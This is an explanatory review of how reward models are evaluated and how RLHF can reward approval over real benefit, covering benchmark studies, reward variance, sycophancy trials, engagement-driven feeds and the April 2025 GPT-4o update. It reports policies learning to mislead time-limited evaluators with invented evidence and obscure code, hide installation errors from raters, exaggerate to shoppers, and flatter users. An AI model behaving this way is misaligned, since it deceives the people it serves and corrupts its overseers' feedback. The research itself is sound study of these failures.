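$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\sigma_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma_{\text{error}}}$$

where each σ is a standard deviation. At 75 per cent accuracy, the errors vary as much as quality does, so on average half of any rise in score is real. At 90 per cent accuracy, about nine-tenths of it is. The experiments didn't follow this pattern closely. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n drew more answers, while with another it fell for nearly every copy, although the accuracies were similar. These differences probably depend on which answers the errors affect.

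The 90 pairs in this experiment are far from independent, because they come from only ten reward models, which differ mainly in their random label noise. Like other experiments with a gold model, this one also can't detect judgment error.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can give opposite rankings

Malik and colleagues measured success using tests with known answers. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The researchers drew the answers from a fairly weak policy because stronger policies were right so often that the choice made little difference.

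They then used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. The policy, a version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3 and fitted to comparisons that included the policy's training prompts | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three fitted to reversed labels | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |
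| Three built on a different chatbot, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu 3 but fitted only to comparisons on other prompts | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance. Without the three models fitted to reversed labels, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark separates terrible reward models from decent ones, but it doesn't rank the decent ones correctly. The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, although it gave the best results of the 17 in best-of-n.

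Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy or its prompts. Only five reward models were mismatched, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it persisted for the Llama-based models when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. They recommend that developers apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own system instead of downloading the finished model.

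Benchmark accuracy may not always predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they judge personalised answers, and compared this ranking with one based on the results of optimising against each model. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two existing benchmarks, all the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

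Some newer reward models are language models that write out reasons before choosing an answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They trained a copy of the same policy against each, and the reward rose steadily both times. One copy kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, while the other's performance collapsed. The reward model used to train the copy that collapsed had more often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it contained a bulleted list. On one benchmark, it had bad reasons for 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for the other reward model.

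Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These higher correlations are probably inflated, because the comparison included few reward models and the researchers had trained some of them specifically to give sound reasons. The researchers also relied on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which reasons were sound.

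*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar problem in a larger training project. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer length much more stable and produced a better policy. Higher *RewardBench* scores did not reliably lead to better policies, and the reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more.

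### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these gaps by reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

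Here *r̄*(*x*) is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt *x*. The variance is high when the policy's likely answers receive very different scores.

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. A reward model that scores them 0.501 and 0.500 is perfectly accurate because it ranks them correctly, but its reward variance is 0.00000025, compared with 0.0225 if the scores equal the true qualities. Reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability according to how far its score exceeds the average. With the compressed scores, neither answer is far from the average, so the training objective is almost flat and the policy barely changes.

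Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average initial reward variance across the training prompts, so dividing that variance by a thousand raises the bound tenfold. For a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every answer, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a gain that an almost wholly inaccurate one produces quickly. The inaccurate model can misrank nearly every answer as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest.

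The researchers tested this with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters and a gold model in place of people. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other systems' answers. A sixth ranked answers exactly as the gold model did but with smaller gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance, so they first put all the models on a common scale.

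The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect models worked better than the gold model. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were only six reward models, and one was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy generally does harm.

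The right amount of variance also depends on the policy. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the reward model that led to the highest gold score was different for different policies. Training with the highest-variance reward model always produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score, but that model was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise as much.

These findings are about how fast a policy learns, not whether the result is safe. A flat objective wastes computing time, but large score gaps that favour bad answers can quickly make the policy worse. In the earlier example with three answers, the worst one, C, already had the highest score. Raising that score from 0.64 to 3 would leave the reward model's accuracy unchanged but make the reward variance about 25 times as large, and the policy would reach C sooner. Razin and colleagues found that, in long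 runs, gains from imperfect reward models levelled off earlier and sometimes reversed. They still consider accuracy desirable because it usually makes reward hacking less likely. For best-of-n, where only the order matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### When the test and the outcome share the raters' mistakes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to judge the trained policies. They had each of nine popular reward models with high *RewardBench* scores label answers to 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the results. Four of the nine trained policies did no better than the original Llama model.

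Among these nine reward models, *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the policies' popularity. Accuracy at predicting 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes had a correlation of 0.77 with popularity, and predicted it better than accuracy at recognising correct answers did.

This is good evidence that a reward model that predicts people's votes helps to produce a policy that wins votes. It is weaker evidence that the policy serves people well, because both sets of votes came from visitors to the same website. If visitors tend to overlook errors in confident answers, a reward model that also overlooks them will predict their votes more accurately, and a policy trained against it will win more of them. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' popularity for style, the correlations for accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those for correctness did not change. A shared taste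 for style would have this effect, though the drop was small.

Suppose raters prefer the worse answer in 100 of 1,000 test comparisons because they miss the same kind of error each time. A reward model that ranks every pair by true quality scores 90 per cent, while one that copies the raters' mistakes scores 100 per cent. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will train on the worse goal, and similar raters will approve of the resulting policy. Giving raters more time would not necessarily prevent such mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries.

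Independently checked answers break this link, but only on questions where someone can check them. Some benchmarks use language models to check the answers, and these models may make some of the same mistakes as the reward models they test.

### What to measure besides accuracy

A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model. A high one suggests that the model will choose well in best-of-n, at least on similar prompts, but it is a poor guide to which of several decent reward models will work best in reinforcement learning. If the labels record only approval, a high score does not show that the reward model avoids mistakes the raters share.

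Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers can reveal extrapolation errors that a general benchmark misses. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models was right on 76 per cent of comparisons between other systems' answers but only 59 per cent of those between the policy's own. They found that such models were poor for training and tended to cause reward hacking. But the evidence is mixed. When Wen and colleagues replaced the benchmark's answers with answers from the policy they were about to train, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome rose slightly for reinforcement learning, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. Answers from the start of training may also differ greatly from those the policy gives later.

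The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. Reward models may be weakest in this range, since Bai and colleagues had found that theirs predicted human preferences less well when it scored both answers highly. Frick and colleagues test the upper tail directly. They draw up to 32 answers whose correctness is known, select the one the reward model scores highest, and plot how often that answer is correct as the number of answers grows. On a coding test, this rate eventually fell for many reward models, so a developer could have seen the problem before any training.

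Training a new policy from scratch tests whether a reward model works for a policy other than the one it was trained alongside. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot's policy and its reward model together, adding new comparisons of the robot's behaviour at intervals. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy that started from random behaviour. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ended up running better, but the new policy ran worse. This is probably because most of the comparisons then showed good running, so the reward model had learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

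Such failures are not inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human-style feedback to correct faulty reward functions in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and new policies trained on the corrected functions still performed almost optimally. The paper nevertheless recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the original correction. A chatbot developer who downloads a finished reward model is in a similar position to the researchers with their frozen one, because the new policy may give answers that the reward model's makers never collected.

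## Trials that compare people's approval with how well they were served

A trial that records people's approval of an answer separately from how well the answer served them can expose mistakes that raters share. Researchers may judge how well an answer served people by comparing it with a known correct answer or by looking at the result of a decision, and some of these standards are much easier to dispute than others.

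### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why a rater with incomplete information may reward the appearance of success. In one example, an AI system installs software on a user's computer and the rater sees only a log of messages. The system can hide error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the log accordingly. With unlimited comparisons, a standard reward model then learns the following score, apart from an added constant:

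$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here *s* is what really happened, *O*(*s*) is the part the rater sees, *B* is the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events *s*′, and *G* is true value.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and, like a hidden failure, leaves the log empty. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 75 per cent chance that the system skipped the step, so the rater scores it −2. Showing errors then averages 2.5 in both value and score. Hiding them lowers the average value to 1 but raises the average score to 4, so training favours hiding them. Showing errors would score higher only if the rater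 put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5 per cent.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Some installations produce no message when they succeed, and a rater who takes silence to mean that the system skipped the step will teach it to write long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the two basic ways to go wrong if the same events always produce the same log. A policy that is best by the raters' score but not in truth must differ from a truly best policy that scores lower in at least one of two ways. It must make raters overestimate it more, or deliver less real value while making them underestimate it less. A policy can do either without any intention to deceive.

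In simulations by Lang and colleagues, raters misjudge because they lack information, so modelling what they failed to see can help. In four cases where standard training missed the best policy, a method that knew the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They set the true values themselves, so nobody can dispute the standard, but the simulations don't measure how often real raters make this mistake.

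### Readers and programmers with a time limit

Raters can also miss an error in front of them because they have no time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and weren't told whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

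Three to five other readers, working without a time limit, had already chosen the right answer to each question, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. These standards may occasionally be wrong, but it is hard to argue that a user is better off with a wrong answer or a broken program.

The policies had only about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar answers.

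| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Evaluators of the question-answering policies chose between two options, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing. These evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of these programs passed every test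 the evaluators wrote but failed the benchmark's tests.

The programming reward is a clear example of a good predictor of human verdicts that is bad to optimise. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, but a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness. When they trained on correctness instead, the policy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

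The question-answering results are less convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages very short. By GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn the right answers and no direct reward for doing so, but it could still learn to sound persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

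Chandna and colleagues then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. With the newer model but shortened passages, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder version of the same flaw in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged the policy to write dense code.

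In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers shorten texts in training, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a person who has no time to read it. Some raters may lack the time, but leaving out the passage makes the experiment a test of what happens when the reward contains little information about correctness. The human trial still shows that a policy trained this way can win more approval without being right more often. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and both groups used models much weaker than today's.

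### Ratings before and after the consequences

Most raters judge advice before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such ratings reward a chatbot for raising people's hopes. If *a* is the user's decision and *U*(*s*, *a*) is its value when the facts are *s*, the two kinds of rating can be written roughly as

$$\text{immediate}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid\text{conversation})}\big[U(s,a)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{hindsight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,a)\big]$$

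The immediate rating averages over the user's beliefs about the facts after the conversation, *b*, so the chatbot can raise it by exaggerating. The hindsight rating averages over the facts from a separate simulation, *P*, that does not use the chatbot's claims. Exaggeration can still change the user's decision, but it can't make the result of that decision look better.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses. In each task, the chatbot could see a table describing three options, while the user had to ask about them. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option without the feature the user needed scored −1. Choosing a suitable option scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

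A language model played the users and raters during training. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true value fell. In the shopping task, true value ended below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. The chatbot once said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a shopping test. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent, but also made four kinds of misleading language more common. That comparison measured the chatbot's language, not what happened to people who relied on it.

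In the hindsight method, raters saw the simulated outcome, such as whether the item met the customer's needs, before giving their rating. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

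| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

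The researchers set the requirements and chose the formula for true value, but the participants' own ratings and returns led to the same conclusion once they knew the facts. That makes the standard hard to reject, though it could be criticised for treating every unsuitable purchase as equally bad, or for not allowing that a real shopper might accept lower resolution for a better price. The evidence is weaker in other respects, because nobody spent their own money and the choices had a quick and clear result, which much of the advice people seek does not. The human trial also left out the chatbot as it was before training, so the evidence that immediate ratings made it worse comes from the simulations.

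### More certainty without more knowledge

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then received another example from a chatbot.

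Suppose someone trying to work out a rule guesses that the numbers go up by two, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. The example is valid, but the chatbot chose it to fit the guess, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow. Batista and Griffiths prove that even a perfectly rational user who takes such examples for unbiased evidence tends to become more certain of the guess. Averaged over many such users, belief in the true rule doesn't increase.

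Only 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule with GPT-5.1's default behaviour, about as many as with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses (8.4 per cent), while 29.5 per cent found it with random examples. The default chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as the confirming one. Flattery alone doesn't explain the result, because 11.8 per cent succeeded with a chatbot told to praise their thinking. Each answer was clearly right or wrong. However, participants rated their own certainty, not the chatbot, so the experiment shows that agreement can mislead people but not that they approve of it.

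### Advice about personal conflicts

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how people reacted to a chatbot that took their side in a conflict. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

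The table gives the estimated effect of a supportive reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale. The measure of willingness to repair the relationship combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Certainty of being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to use the adviser again |
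|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Participants' own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the supportive adviser more. Half of those who received support apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with three-quarters of those who received criticism. People rated the same reply lower if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

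Whether the supported participants were worse off depends on who was in the wrong. The imagined conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the person asking to be at fault. This is an outside standard, though it reflects one online community and largely American norms. In the live chats, nobody judged who had been right. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and participants gave the chatbot only their own side. Some may have owed no apology, and for them, being more willing to apologise would not show that the critical chatbot had served them better.

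In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from support making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them more contrite. People might also have rated the critical chatbot lower partly because they reasonably disliked blanket condemnation.

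In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also found that a more even-handed assistant received lower ratings. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly challenged them. It was 82 per cent accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60 per cent with no special instructions and 9 per cent when told to agree strongly. About 400 people either discussed politics with one version or used it for feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though it was designed to be respectful. The version told to agree strongly was not rated significantly higher than the default.

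This is evidence of a gap between accuracy and approval, but not of harm to users. The accuracy figures come from benchmark questions, not from the participants' conversations. Another language model graded the finished emails using the marking scheme of an English exam, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. The political discussions had no right answer, and the version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their minds.

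Some people may also knowingly choose a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. It is not a mistake to want to feel understood, but a developer would be wrong to treat the choice as evidence of good advice.

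People's stated intentions also don't always match what they do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier work in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants entered a lottery for £97 of real money. After talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody, they decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed their decisions. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings, because giving to charity is very different from making up with a friend. Their study measured intentions and did not follow participants to see whether they repaired their relationships.

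## Records from recommendation systems and chatbots in use

Social media companies were training systems on people's behaviour long before chatbots became popular. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as optimising for revealed preferences, because they treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. Predicted engagement plays the same role as a reward model's score, but it is learned from clicks and viewing time instead of raters' comparisons.

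### The host who refills the bowl

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a story about a party to show how inferring preferences from behaviour can go wrong. A guest eats nearly all the chips in a bowl, so the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest eats those too, then goes home wishing they had eaten fewer. The host was right that the guest would eat more chips but wrong to infer that the guest would be glad of them. If the bowl had held salad, the same inference would probably have been correct.

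Their model applies this to someone scrolling through a feed. An impulsive self, system 1, moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective self, system 2, decides whether to open the platform, and can leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1. Peysakhovich's simulated dieter had a similar conflict, but here the platform chooses the items and sees only how long each session lasts.

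Three numbers describe the content. Its moreishness, *p*, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. Its span, *q*, is the chance that system 2 still wants another item after each one. Its value, *v*, is the average worth of an item to system 2 while that interest lasts. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

System 2 wants to be there for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes *W*. The totals for a session are therefore

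$$\text{welfare}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \text{engagement}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the user expects welfare to be negative, they don't open the platform.

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. The platform could lengthen sessions by making its content more moreish or by making it interesting for longer:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Average items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
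| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.909 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

The last two kinds of content produce sessions of the same length, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth 20. A platform that measured only session length couldn't tell them apart. If it kept increasing moreishness, engagement would rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

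Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If value rises with moreishness, welfare can rise at first and then fall while engagement keeps growing, much as true quality does in overoptimisation. This can happen without any extrapolation error, even if the platform predicts session length perfectly, because the loss comes from treating a long session as a good one.

Like Peysakhovich, Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as the person's own. Someone who enjoys an aimless evening online might disagree.

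### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore engagement. They note in their poster that the calculus tutorial with the most views may be the best one.

They prove that when maximising engagement gives users worse content than the platform could have offered, that content must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur without any lapse of self-control. For example, someone who wants to connect headphones to a phone is best served by one clear video, but several poor ones will keep them watching for longer.

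Engagement is therefore a safe target if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Suppose that *p* never exceeds *a*, that *v* always lies within *b* of some typical value *v*₀, and that *W* is 1. Then

$$\text{welfare lost by maximising engagement}\;\le\; 2bT+\frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where *T* is the average session length with the content that is best for the user. If *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.05, *v*₀ is 2 and *T* is 10, the loss is at most 1.2, when the best content is worth about 10.

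A platform can't observe *p* or *v* directly, but it can survey a small sample of users to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. It is also a bad sign if sessions get longer while fewer people open the platform. A platform could also insert reminders to take a break, since users who often leave at a reminder were probably staying on impulse.

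### How much use comes from poor self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The estimate is based on a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults. People who were temporarily given incentives to use social media less continued to use it less after the incentives ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. Letting people set limits on their future screen time also substantially reduced use, which suggests that they were not content with their own behaviour.

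The figure of 31 per cent comes from fitting an economic model to these results, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. It also gives priority to what people want in advance over what they do in the moment. Even on this estimate, more than two-thirds of use has some other cause, so engagement is still useful evidence of what people want.

Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. In the two-selves model, system 2 foresees exactly what system 1 will do and stays away from the platform when a visit would do more harm than good. Real users who underestimate their impulsiveness may keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off, so the sudden departures that would reveal the platform's mistake might never happen.

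### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to compare engagement with people's stated wishes. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

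Predicting engagement helped a little overall, since people wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the recent political posts (by 0.18). The algorithm's political posts expressed much more anger (0.75) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform.

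These were reactions to single posts at one moment. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that their ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. The experiment couldn't detect a slower effect, in which people learn to write the kind of post an algorithm promotes.

Milli and colleagues then ranked posts by stated preference, taking the ten that each person most wanted to see from a pool of about twenty. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side, and less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. People's considered wishes may therefore reinforce the views they already hold,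 and a platform wouldn't avoid this by appealing to system 2.

When a person rated several posts equally, the researchers also tried breaking the tie in favour of posts without hostility towards political opponents, instead of at random. The resulting selection had much less hostility and did not show readers more posts from their own side. However, this rule adds a judgement about what is good for public debate to the reader's stated preferences. The pool of posts was also very small, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more civil posts to choose from might get different results.

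### A reply is not a request for more

More recent work suggests that the type of engagement matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts.

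People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among the posts from those accounts, the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a slightly positive one for Republicans, so the mismatch may not affect everyone.

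The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for posts they replied to was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply because they disagree. X's published code nevertheless gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm responds to an angry reply by showing similar posts, the user will see more posts that anger them and may reply to those too.

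Epstein and colleagues did not test this feedback loop causally. Their records of personal engagement covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and fewer than 7 per cent of those interactions were replies. The explanation is plausible. If it is right, predicting replies more accurately would make the problem worse, but a platform could reduce the harm by giving replies less weight while still using behaviour as evidence.

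### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem when it gave more weight to users' ratings in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

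In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

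OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, including tests of the model's behaviour. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

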